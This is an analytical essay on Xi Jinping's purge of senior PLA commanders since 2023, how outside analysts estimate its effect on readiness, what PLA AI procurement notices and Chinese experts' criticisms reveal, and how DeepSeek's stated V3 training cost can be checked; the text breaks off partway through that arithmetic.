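Xi Jinping leads both the Chinese Communist Party and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Since 2023 he has removed most of the PLA's top commanders. Foreign analysts agree that the purge is very large, but disagree about how much it has weakened the PLA and for how long. Nobody can yet check estimates of the PLA the way investigators checked estimates of Iraq's weapons after the invasion.

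### From the Rocket Force to the Fifth Plenum

The purge first became visible in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear and conventional missiles. In 2023 Xi replaced its commander, Li Yuchao, with a naval officer, Wang Houbin. The party expelled Wang in October 2025. A year later, an analyst told Singh of The Indian Express that no successor had appeared in public. The defence minister, Li Shangfu, was last seen in public in late August 2023. The party expelled him in June 2024, according to The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026). In May 2026 he and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, received suspended death sentences for corruption.

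The removals then reached the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. In 2022 its members were Xi and six senior officers. On 17 October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who ran the PLA's political department. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. Both men had combat experience, which is rare in the PLA, and outsiders had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally. The Straits Times' *China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports that the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, expelled Zhang and Liu in September 2026.

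The party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its Fifth Plenum, a full meeting held in Beijing from 26 to 29 October 2026. RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo* reports that the committee disciplined 34 of its full and alternate members, of whom 18 were civilians and 16 were from the military. Some reports give 33, the number expelled from the party. The official communiqué, reproduced in HK01's *五中全會* (2026), put attendance at 162 full members, or 79% of the original 205. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) gives 74%, apparently because it includes alternate members.

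The plenum also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He and Xi are now the only members of the seven-seat commission. Zhang Shengmin made his career in political work and discipline, and previously ran the military's anti-corruption body.

### How CSIS counted 101 officers

Reports that Xi has removed more than 100 senior officers come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) built a database of generals and lieutenant generals purged or potentially purged since 2022. They counted 36 who were officially purged and listed another 65 as missing or potentially purged because they had missed important meetings that analysts expected them to attend. At least 46 officers went missing this way in 2025.

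An officer's absence is weaker evidence of a purge than an expulsion notice. Wang Qiang, who led one of the PLA's five theatre commands, went missing, reappeared and was then replaced. Dong Jun, the current defence minister, seems to have survived an investigation. Early counts of the Red Army purge were wrong partly because they included officers who later returned to service. But the Fifth Plenum gives some support to CSIS's method. Its 16 military cases included Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom CSIS had already counted as purged, so it may have confirmed the fall of up to 14 others who had only been missing.

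The share of the leadership affected is also easy to misstate. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), the political scientist Taylor Fravel counts 176 senior posts and estimates that the purge has affected about 52% of them. The Cipher Brief's *China's Military Purges Were Larger Than We Thought* drew on his count to report that 101 of the 176 top officers had left their posts, which would be 57%. This is wrong because some posts had lost more than one holder and 11 of the 101 officers had already retired.

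### Why analysts disagree about readiness

The vacancies are the most direct sign of damage. Of 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February 2026, only 11 had a permanent holder. Acting officers filled 23, 12 seemed to be empty, and there was no information about six. Fravel points out that the purge has removed more than a third of the officers eligible for the theatre commands and equivalent posts, and that an officer normally serves three to five years in a grade before promotion. Xi can promote officers sooner, but they will have less experience.

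Lin and colleagues also looked for effects on the PLA's large exercises around Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. They compared how long the PLA took to respond to events that angered the Chinese government.

| Exercise | Event that preceded it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Inauguration of Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te | 3 days |
| October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | 4 days |
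| April 2025 | A speech by Lai | 19 days |
| December 2025 | A record American arms sale to Taiwan | 12 days |

The Eastern Theatre Command, which would lead operations against Taiwan, had no commander from March to December 2025. Its April exercise looked hastily organised. The command did not announce a name for it until the second day, and many of the activities had little connection with one another. Xi appointed a new commander on 22 December, and a larger, better planned exercise began a week later.

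The comparison rests on only four exercises, and the PLA had more chance to prepare for the two in 2024. Both followed dates that Taiwan had fixed in advance, so the PLA could have had its forces ready, which was harder for the events of 2025. Lin accepts that the Chinese government may also have delayed the 2025 exercises for political reasons. Acting officers must have done much of the planning for the December exercise before the new commander arrived, which suggests that they can manage complicated work.

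The PLA also held only six exercises with Russia in 2025, down from 14 the year before, and none of the six combined several services. The Joint Staff Department helps plan the more complex of these exercises, and three of its deputy chiefs were probably purged during 2025. But the number of exercises also depends on Russia, so the drop is only moderate evidence of trouble in Beijing.

Lin and colleagues found, however, that routine Chinese military activity increased overall in 2025 around Taiwan, in the South China Sea and near Japan. Suyash Desai, another contributor to the CSIS collection, found that the number of exercises near the Indian border had stayed roughly constant although the purge had removed six senior officials there. He is unsure about the quality of those exercises. Frightened officers might stick to safe, scripted routines, or they might train harder to prove their loyalty,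 and the count of exercises would be the same in either case.

Activity rose again in the western Pacific in October and November 2026. Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, thinks this was probably several overlapping operations rather than a single coordinated exercise. If so, it shows that the PLA can keep many ships and aircraft busy, but is much weaker evidence of whether its headquarters could run a war. There is also some evidence that more demanding operations have continued. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*, reports a US congressional commission's judgement that operations around Taiwan grew in scale and sophistication during 2026.

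Analysts therefore tend to agree that the PLA can carry on its daily work and would find an invasion of Taiwan harder, but they disagree about operations in between. Fravel lists a blockade among the large operations that inexperienced leaders would struggle with. Thomas Christensen, writing in the same collection, thinks a blockade would be relatively easy for China and that Xi almost certainly has great confidence in it. They differ mostly over how much coordination a blockade needs, which can't be determined from the number of purged generals.

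### The claim that the purge will make the PLA stronger

The official Chinese view is that removing corrupt officers improves the armed forces. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who now runs a think tank, told The Straits Times that the removals strengthen the forces' "overall combat effectiveness". The PLA's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of causing enormous damage to combat effectiveness.

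The party had a reason to say that the army's most senior commanders had made it worse at fighting, whether or not this was true, because the accusation justifies their removal. Soviet officers likewise found it useful after Stalin's death to blame him for the defeats of 1941. These statements should therefore barely change an outsider's estimate, even though armies rarely make such accusations.

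Some foreign analysts reach a similar conclusion for better reasons. Joel Wuthnow, of the US National Defense University, expects disruption now but possibly a more capable PLA by the 2030s, because the officers Xi promotes will be younger, better educated and more familiar with technology, and will inherit the weapons their predecessors bought. John Culver, of the Brookings Institution, describes a precedent. Between 1989 and 1992, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, the party replaced six of seven regional commanders and shrank the commission from ten members to four. The officers who emerged from that struggle later modernised the PLA.

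The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London, also expects the damage to be temporary. Torode (2026) reports in *Xi's military purge 'creating serious gaps in command'* that the institute found "serious deficiencies" in the command structure but thought modernisation would probably continue. These judgements are compatible with Lin's, since hers covers the next few years and Wuthnow's covers the next decade. Estimators need to give a date, as the foreign attachés in Moscow did in 1938.

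In its annual report on the Chinese military, published on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon judged that China was still moving towards Xi's goals for 2027 despite the purges. Those goals include the ability to win a war over Taiwan. *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (Noury, 2025) notes that the report calls China's recent build-up "historic". *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) summarises the main finding as progress and disruption at the same time. New ships and missiles are good evidence of progress in equipment, but they do not show whether commanders can use them well together. The report also appeared a month before Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli came under investigation, so it could not take their removal into account.

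### What foreign sailors and pilots told CSIS

Outsiders can also ask people who regularly meet the PLA. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, November 2026), a CSIS study, draws on Chinese military writings, other documents and interviews with sailors, pilots, soldiers and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan. Most of the interviewees did not want to be named.

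The title is Chinese leaders' phrase for the habits of an army that has not fought for a long time. China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. The study finds that the PLA has improved in almost every area, but would probably struggle in wartime with anti-submarine warfare, operations far from China and cooperation between its services. It also criticises dual command, in which a political commissar shares authority with the military commander and may slow decisions.

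Ma (2026) reports in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* that researchers found through interviews that the Chinese air force is far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. The researchers also found that Chinese units often train to a script and sometimes falsify the results. Chinese studies have dismissed some pilot training as "nanny-style", and one Chinese scholar complained that training had too little "smell of gunpowder".

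Unlike the attachés of 1938, the foreign operators can watch Chinese crews at work. A pilot who meets Chinese aircraft every week can judge how their pilots fly and whether they cope with surprises. But he sees them only in peacetime, so he cannot tell whether their headquarters could direct hundreds of aircraft in a war. The interviewees also serve in armed forces that work closely together, so their opinions are probably not independent.

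The complaints in Chinese publications are useful evidence because they are awkward for the PLA. But military writers everywhere criticise training to improve it, and a complaint may describe a fault that the PLA is already correcting. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies concentrated too much on strengths. Their study is therefore better evidence of particular weaknesses than of how the PLA would perform overall.

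The PLA's dual command, little combat experience and poor anti-submarine forces are weak evidence of what the purge has done, because all three predate 2023. Blaming the purge for them would repeat the mistake foreign observers made about the Winter War.

### Missiles filled with water

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had linked the Rocket Force purge to faulty equipment, including some missiles that contained water instead of fuel and some silos in western China with lids that did not work properly. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the intelligence, and readers could not tell whether the claims came from an intercepted message, an agent or an analyst's inference.

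The claim about water is hard to take literally for much of China's missile force. Most of the newer missiles use solid fuel, which the manufacturer casts inside the missile, so nobody can drain it and replace it with water. Older liquid-fuelled missiles, such as the DF-5, have tanks that could hold water, but crews can leave them empty until shortly before launch, and water in them could have an innocent use, such as testing for leaks.

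The story may also be a mistranslation. The Chinese verb *zhushui*, "to inject water", can mean to pad something out, a sense that comes from pumping water into meat to make it heavier. An official who complained about "watered" missiles might have meant that a supplier had inflated the price or exaggerated the performance.

Faulty silo lids are easier to believe, because a builder could save money on them and hope that nobody checked. Other evidence makes such fraud plausible. Lin and colleagues report that the Rocket Force investigation covers corrupt procurement going back to 2015, when the force took its present form. Jones and colleagues list defective weapons and false maintenance records among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA. Neither source confirms the specific claims, and neither does the removal of the force's commanders, since Xi could have dismissed them for taking bribes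 on missiles that worked. Later descriptions of defective Chinese missiles may simply repeat the Bloomberg report.

If missiles or silos were defective, officers must have certified equipment that they had not tested or knew to be faulty. The commission's records would then have listed more working missiles than China had. A spy who stole the PLA's readiness tables would have obtained authentic documents with inflated numbers. Satellite photographs would not have corrected the error, because they show how many silos there are but not whether the missiles inside would work. Both sources would have led outsiders to overestimate the force.

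If Xi learned about the defects in 2023, he has had three years to have them repaired, so an analyst who still assumes that most Chinese missiles are useless might underestimate the force.

### What Xi and outsiders can still learn

Besides affecting capability, the purge may have changed what Xi hears. The investigations may have uncovered false reports about weapons, but they may also discourage officers from telling him about other problems.

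Christensen raises the possibility that Zhang Youxia and others were purged because they doubted that the PLA could meet Xi's goals for 2027. If so, their successors have a strong reason to pass on only good news. Outsiders don't know whether this was the reason, but officers who merely suspect it have the same reason to keep quiet. The Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated* (2026) argues that the commission has become an extension of Xi's will and is no longer a forum for military decisions.

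An overconfident Xi might order an operation his forces could not carry out. An accurate foreign estimate of the PLA's weaknesses would then be a poor guide to his decisions, much as an accurate estimate of Iraq's weapons would not have explained Saddam Hussein's behaviour. Christensen nevertheless thinks Xi's lack of faith in his generals makes an invasion less likely in the next year or two. Xi could distrust the PLA now and become overconfident later, if he believes reports that his new commanders have fixed it.

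Foreigners have lost some of their contacts. Zhang Youxia met Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, in August 2024. National Herald's *China's military purge fuels doubts over Beijing's combat readiness, report warns* relays an analysis that such exchanges have since dwindled and that many of the officers Washington wanted to talk to are gone. In January 2026 a newspaper reported an accusation that Zhang had passed nuclear secrets to the United States. Christensen thinks the accusation is probably false, and the official notices did not repeat it. Even so, other officers now have good reason to avoid foreigners, as Soviet officers did in 1938.

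The purge has also produced some new information. CSIS used expulsion notices, court sentences and absences from party meetings to build its database. But these mostly show who has gone and contain little about how well the replacements do their jobs, which analysts need to know to estimate readiness.

### Removals in the defence industry and military research

The purge has reached the people who build weapons as well as those who would use them. Torode reports that it has affected weapons development, procurement and defence academia. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the Fifth Plenum confirmed penalties against Jin Zhuanglong, a former industry minister, and Ma Xingrui, a former party chief of Xinjiang. Ma was earlier president of a state company that makes rockets and missiles. *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), a Freedom Bunker blog post relaying a Bloomberg tally, also lists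 former heads of two aerospace companies and the main state shipbuilder.

These men managed very large organisations, and removing them could delay contracts or make their successors more cautious. It could also stop them from overcharging for bad equipment. Job titles alone are a poor guide to the effect on weapons. Ma, for example, had left the rocket company years before his fall, and the charges against him reportedly included selling promotions and family corruption.

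There is much less evidence about purges among people who work on artificial intelligence (AI). The CSIS database covers only generals and lieutenant generals, so it would leave out a civilian scientist or a colonel who ran an important AI laboratory. Its most relevant entries cover the leaders of two forces that the PLA created in 2024. As of February 2026, the leaders of the Cyberspace Force had kept their posts. The Information Support Force, which runs military networks, had kept its commander but had probably lost its political commissar. These entries don't show what happened to the people who design or test AI systems.

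Waldinger could measure the damage to German science because he had records of individual scientists. To do the same for the PLA, analysts would need to identify its AI researchers, find out who had left and check whether their projects slowed down. Without such evidence, the number of purged generals is not a good reason to raise or lower an estimate of China's military AI, because the purge could have removed officers who supported AI projects or officers who obstructed them.

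### Lim on AI and the missing commanders

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) proposes a different connection between the purges and AI. He argues that both reflect Xi's difficulty in controlling an army whose competence he does not fully trust. In his view, Xi removes commanders because he distrusts them, and hopes that machines can make up for what the remaining ones lack. The PLA is running out of experienced human commanders, while its official newspaper keeps promising that AI will only assist them.

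Lim used combinations of keywords to search more than 145,000 articles that the PLA Daily newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026 for statements that a human commander makes the final decision or bears responsibility for it. The number of articles with such statements rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513. If all the articles about commanders' authority were also about AI, their share of the AI coverage rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Most of the increase therefore came from the newspaper writing more about AI, although such statements also became somewhat more common within that coverage.

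The promise is a self-report, and the PLA could publish it whatever its plans were. Lim accepts that the articles cannot show what officers privately believe, and treats them as evidence of a position the PLA has repeatedly authorised. This is reasonable, because a change in the official line would be worth noticing even if the existing line was insincere.

His explanation of Xi's motives is harder to check. The PLA was already writing about AI in 2018, five years before the present purge began, and it would have reason to want AI even if Xi trusted all his generals. Brian Hart, who co-wrote the CSIS database study, suggests that Xi may promote younger officers because they have more experience with AI systems. In that case the purge could speed up the PLA's use of AI even if Xi has no plan to replace commanders with it.

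AI would also be a poor remedy for false reporting. If units falsify their training results, a system that learns from those results will learn the same errors, and Xi may find its advice more convincing because no ambitious general wrote it. Lim's argument would gain support if the PLA began buying systems that choose between plans or issue orders, rather than ones that only sort information for a commander. Its purchase notices could show such a change.

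## Reading the Chinese military's AI programme from its purchase notices

The PLA publishes many of its requests for AI equipment so that companies can bid for the work. Outsiders can use these notices to see what particular units wanted and to test Lim's idea that Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he distrusts. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 notices from January 2023 to December 2024. All three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

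A purchase notice is better evidence of what the PLA wants than an article in its newspaper, because a unit that misdescribes its needs will get the wrong product. Probasco and colleagues found the notices surprisingly specific, even about space and cyber operations. They think the PLA was trying to reach commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. The PLA could plant some false notices to mislead foreigners, but real companies would waste time bidding on them, so it would struggle to fake thousands.

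### How CSET found and sorted the notices

The researchers started with a larger collection of procurement documents, including open tenders, requests for price quotations and notices that a unit intended to buy something. They used a list of keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to pick out the relevant ones. The keywords came from an earlier CSET study of contracts, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). They range from "neural network" to much broader words such as "algorithm" and "unmanned".

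CSET counts a notice as AI-related if it "may involve" AI systems, hardware that could support them, or data collection. A large camera network could qualify, so the 9,000 notices are not requests for 9,000 AI systems. The language model also translated the notices into English, and the researchers checked some of the translations. They then read a large share of the notices themselves, looking for those about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later reports.

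The researchers did not count how many notices fell under each use, because many gave too little detail or covered several uses. The emphasis they report on finding submarines, for example, is their judgement from reading the notices, not a measured share. Some of the wording was also ambiguous. The Chinese term for "target" can mean any object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites might be ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers included doubtful cases, which is sensible when looking for early signs of a programme but probably makes the programme look larger than it is.

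### What the PLA asked for

Some units wanted software to help commanders decide what to do. One type of system would gather news, social media posts and business data to forecast social unrest and political tension. At least one notice was for help with planning responses to major events, and another was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. But few of the targeting requests went beyond finding, identifying and tracking things. The notices therefore give Lim's argument only limited support. Probasco and colleagues also believe that the PLA wants decision software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement, but a list of required functions does not show the buyer's motive.

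Many notices sought AI for use at sea, such as systems to recognise submarines from sonar data, help torpedoes home in on targets and predict underwater temperatures, which affect how far sonar can detect things. CSET had already found a focus on undersea surveillance in its 2021 study of PLA contracts. Requests that recur over several years are good evidence of a priority. They also suggest that the PLA had not yet solved the problem, because a unit rarely asks for a system if it already has one that works well.

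Other notices dealt with propaganda and internal security. One unit wanted a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people). Another unit wanted to detect deepfakes. One notice, about guarding military sites, was for over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses. Another was for software to search phones for signs that their owners had been gambling.

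Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. They conclude that the PLA is trying out AI very widely and probably expects many projects to fail. They say they cannot tell how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting the technology.

### From a request to a working system

Evidence about a military technology can be ordered from signs of interest to signs of capability: a doctrinal article, a request, a contract, a prototype, a parade display, an exercise and use in war. This order follows the stages a weapon usually goes through, but it is only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, because a signed contract can be more informative than a parade.

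McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 contract award notices from the same two years, naming 1,560 winning organisations. State-owned arms companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA were the leading suppliers, but firms that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts. The 2,090 contracts with a listed price were worth $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

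The number of awards rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The PLA may have bought more, or published more of what it bought.

Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests does not give the share of requests that succeeded, because one project can produce several notices and the PLA may not publish the result. WireScreen, a commercial research firm, did find failed tenders among the PLA's attempts to buy Nvidia chips.

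Projects can also fail after the PLA signs a contract. If half of all requests led to a contract, half of the contracts produced something that worked, and units adopted half of what worked, then one request in eight would lead to a system in use. Nobody outside China knows the real fractions. With these invented ones, ten separate projects to detect submarines would have a 74% chance of producing at least one system in use. But that calculation assumes the projects fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten lack good sonar recordings, they may all fail.

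### Recorded Future on generative AI

In *Artificial Eyes*, Haver (2025) looked for a narrower set of purchases, in which the PLA or the Chinese arms industry sought generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) for intelligence work. She works for Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence to companies and governments and so has a reason to make threats sound important. Her conclusions are cautious, however, and she grades them with the vocabulary of the US intelligence agencies, in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%.

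She found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of an organisation buying it or trying to buy it for intelligence. Fifteen more cases were plausible, but the documents contained too little detail to confirm them. One of the three likely buyers was a state shipbuilder's research institute, and another could have been a PLA unit or an arms company. The third, probably part of the PLA, wanted software to search internet data for early signs of infectious disease.

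If the three judgements are independent and each has a 55 to 80% chance of being right, there is a 91 to 99% chance that at least one is right, but only a 17 to 51% chance that all three are. Haver's general claim that such buying has probably begun is therefore more likely to be right than any one of her examples. However, the same analyst interpreted all three documents, so her mistakes may not be independent.

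Probasco and colleagues quote a notice about infectious disease in almost the same words, so the two studies probably found the same document. This makes it more likely that the notice was real, but counting two purchases would repeat the mistake analysts made with Curveball's reports. Haver also found the bidding results, in which a Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge, came first, so the project got at least as far as choosing a supplier.

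Haver judges it "very likely" that the PLA quickly adopted models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for others to run. By late May 2025 she had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement records, though some were repeated references to the same document. She rates it only "likely" that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence, because the evidence is a claim by TRS, a Chinese software contractor.

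TRS said in its 2024 annual report that it had earned 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) from open-source intelligence work, and that the customers for its intelligence model included "multiple defense departments". A company risks penalties if it invents revenue, so the sales figure is fairly good evidence. Its claim that DeepSeek had greatly improved the model's "practical effectiveness" is weaker evidence because, as Haver warns, companies selling these tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

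Patents need similar care. A patent shows that engineers have designed something and want to own the design, but the army may never use it. In October 2024, for example, a research academy belonging to NORINCO, a state arms maker, applied for a patent on a model that would support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The patent office granted it in May 2025.

Requests continued after the period that Probasco and colleagues studied. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a March 2025 notice for a cyber training system that would connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack". In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate text, analyse flight paths and compare images. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is deploying those models", but later accept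 that the notices do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, which fits their evidence better. They were arguing for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and "deploying" makes the need sound more urgent than "requesting".

### Drones at the Victory Parade

China's military parade of September 2025 prominently featured uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. China announced such drones as AI-enabled, but the announcement is weak evidence, because China could have made it just as easily if a human operator had to steer every one of them.

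Spectators could learn something about the drones' size, shape and possible weapons, but they could not see the software. A drone that chooses its own route looks the same as one that needs constant instructions when both are on the back of a truck, and a full-size mock-up may look much like either. Foreign observers at the Soviet air display of 1955 only miscounted the bombers. A parade of drones leaves more uncertainty, because an observer could count every vehicle correctly and still not know what any of them can do without a human operator.

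The label "AI-enabled" is also too vague to test. It could describe a drone that merely keeps itself level or one that picks out a ship and attacks it after losing contact with its operator. An observer would need to see how the drone deals with jamming, decoys or a target that moves unexpectedly to tell which it is. An exercise could show this only if the opposing side were free to depart from the script. Foreign operators told CSIS in interviews that Chinese units often train to a script.

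The table puts the evidence in order.

| Step | Evidence | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal article | A PLA Daily article of August 2024 on AI models in command (Haver) | The PLA allows public discussion of the idea |
| Request | More than 9,000 notices (Probasco and colleagues) | Units wanted these things and planned to pay |
| Contract | 2,857 award notices (McFaul and colleagues) | The PLA chose suppliers |
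| Prototype | A contractor's video of its military AI model (Haver) | Someone has built software to demonstrate |
| Parade display | Drones shown in September 2025 (The Decoder) | China can produce the vehicles, or models of them |
| Exercise | None in these studies | Whether ordinary crews can use the system |
| Use in war | None in these studies | Whether it works against an enemy |

### What Chinese experts say is wrong

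Chinese specialists have also criticised their own side's progress in print. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these and arms-industry researchers wrote 16. Most of the others came from civilian universities or gave no affiliation.

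Many of these writers thought that China was behind the United States. They complained that the PLA was poor at collecting, managing and analysing data, lacked high-end sensors, and had weak technical standards and testing. They doubted that its networks would survive cyberattacks or that its communications would keep working in an intense war. Some feared that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or start a war.

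These criticisms are self-reports, and there are good reasons to take them seriously. Specialists wrote them in Chinese for other specialists, who would notice obvious errors. Bresnick thinks the writers are unlikely to have misrepresented the technology on purpose. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so a writer who does it anyway may believe the problem is serious. Censorship also probably removes more complaints than boasts.

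But an author may also gain by describing a gap. A laboratory that makes sensors has a reason to say that the PLA needs better ones, and an officer who wants new testing rules has a reason to stress the failures of the old ones. Bresnick does not make this argument, but Ovchinnikov's reported remark about winning money for Soviet biology by offering a weapon shows how the incentive can work. Haver describes a June 2024 article in which military and civilian researchers warned that current language models invented facts too often for direct use in intelligence, and presented a specialised model they had built. The warning may be true, but it also helped to justify their model.

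Bresnick's method might also slightly exaggerate the weaknesses. Because direct criticism is risky, he treated some recommendations for future work as signs of present shortcomings, but an author who recommends better sensors may just think that every army should keep improving them. Many authors would also not have known about the PLA's secret projects, so they could have honestly described a gap that another unit had already closed.

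The collection of articles ends in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than two years before the PLA began asking for DeepSeek models. Units can now adapt a capable commercial model instead of training their own, although estimates of how capable those models are depend on outside tests. This helps less with the other complaints, because a model trained mostly on public text does not provide secret sonar recordings, better sensors or a way to test whether a targeting system is safe. The purges have also given officers another reason to keep criticism out of print, so a fall in published complaints since 2022 would not show that the problems had gone.

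### What the notices leave out

The CSET studies could not include classified purchases. Purchases for the most important weapons are probably classified, which would explain why Probasco and colleagues found no such weapons in the notices. If the PLA were building an AI system to help control nuclear forces, for example, it would have little reason to advertise for suppliers. The lack of such a notice is therefore almost no evidence that the system does not exist, just as the Soviet General Staff's silence about Biopreparat was almost no evidence that Biopreparat did not exist.

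Public notices can also disappear. The notices used for the *Wish List* are no longer online, and award notices from early 2023 are missing from the contract study. Haver reports that China has taken significant steps to stop foreigners collecting open information. If it closes more websites to foreign readers, outsiders could find fewer notices even while the PLA is buying more.

Other researchers cannot easily check the conclusions either. Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual notices because the documents were sensitive, and invited readers with questions to contact them. Recorded Future also withholds its procurement documents. CSET was more open with its 2021 study, releasing 343 contract notices in *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

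Above all, the notices do not show whether a delivered system works. One request was for cameras that could identify a person from a side view of the face with up to 97% accuracy. A supplier's cameras might meet that standard on clear test photographs but fail on a moving crowd at night. Repeat orders would be better evidence, because a unit has less reason to reorder a system that worked poorly. But McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can later win non-public ones. Outsiders may therefore see many of the PLA's experiments but lose track of those that succeed.

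## Chinese AI models: developers' claims against outside tests

PLA units have asked for systems built on DeepSeek's models, so an estimate of China's military AI depends partly on how good Chinese commercial models are. The companies that make these models publish their own costs and test scores. Unlike American analysts in 1960, who could not test Soviet missiles themselves, outsiders can check some of these claims, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run.

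### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training it at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls.

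| Stage of training | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on a large body of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, to follow instructions and reason better | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated plainly that the total excluded its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which developers change one part of a design to see how much it matters. The total also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. Post-training used material from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, which are built for step-by-step reasoning, and the 5,000 hours listed for post-training can hardly have covered training that R1 model as well.

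The programmer Simon Willison read the figure roughly as DeepSeek had presented it, concluding in *DeepSeek v3* that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. Many others took it for the cost of something larger. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $600 billion of its market value in one day. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributes the fall to the belief that DeepSeek had trained R1 with a fraction of the resources of big American companies, although the figure was for V3. The same article then makes the opposite mistake, giving DeepSeek's "true costs" as $1.6 billion, which was an estimate for all its servers rather than for training one model.

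American costs were no clearer. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* notes that nobody knew what American executives had included in their much larger training figures. It adds that the heads of investor-funded companies benefit from quoting the largest plausible cost, while a company short of chips benefits from quoting only the cost of its final training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, where he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

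Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than one would expect. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 was enough worse than the best American models to account for another twofold difference in cost. A model costing an eighth as much as American models of a year earlier would then be on trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down its achievement, but he accepted the $6 million figure for the final run.

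### Checking the claim by arithmetic

Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these run the token through the model, and four work out how to adjust the parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it is divided into many specialised parts ("experts") and activates a few at a time. DeepSeek reports training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run needed about

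6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

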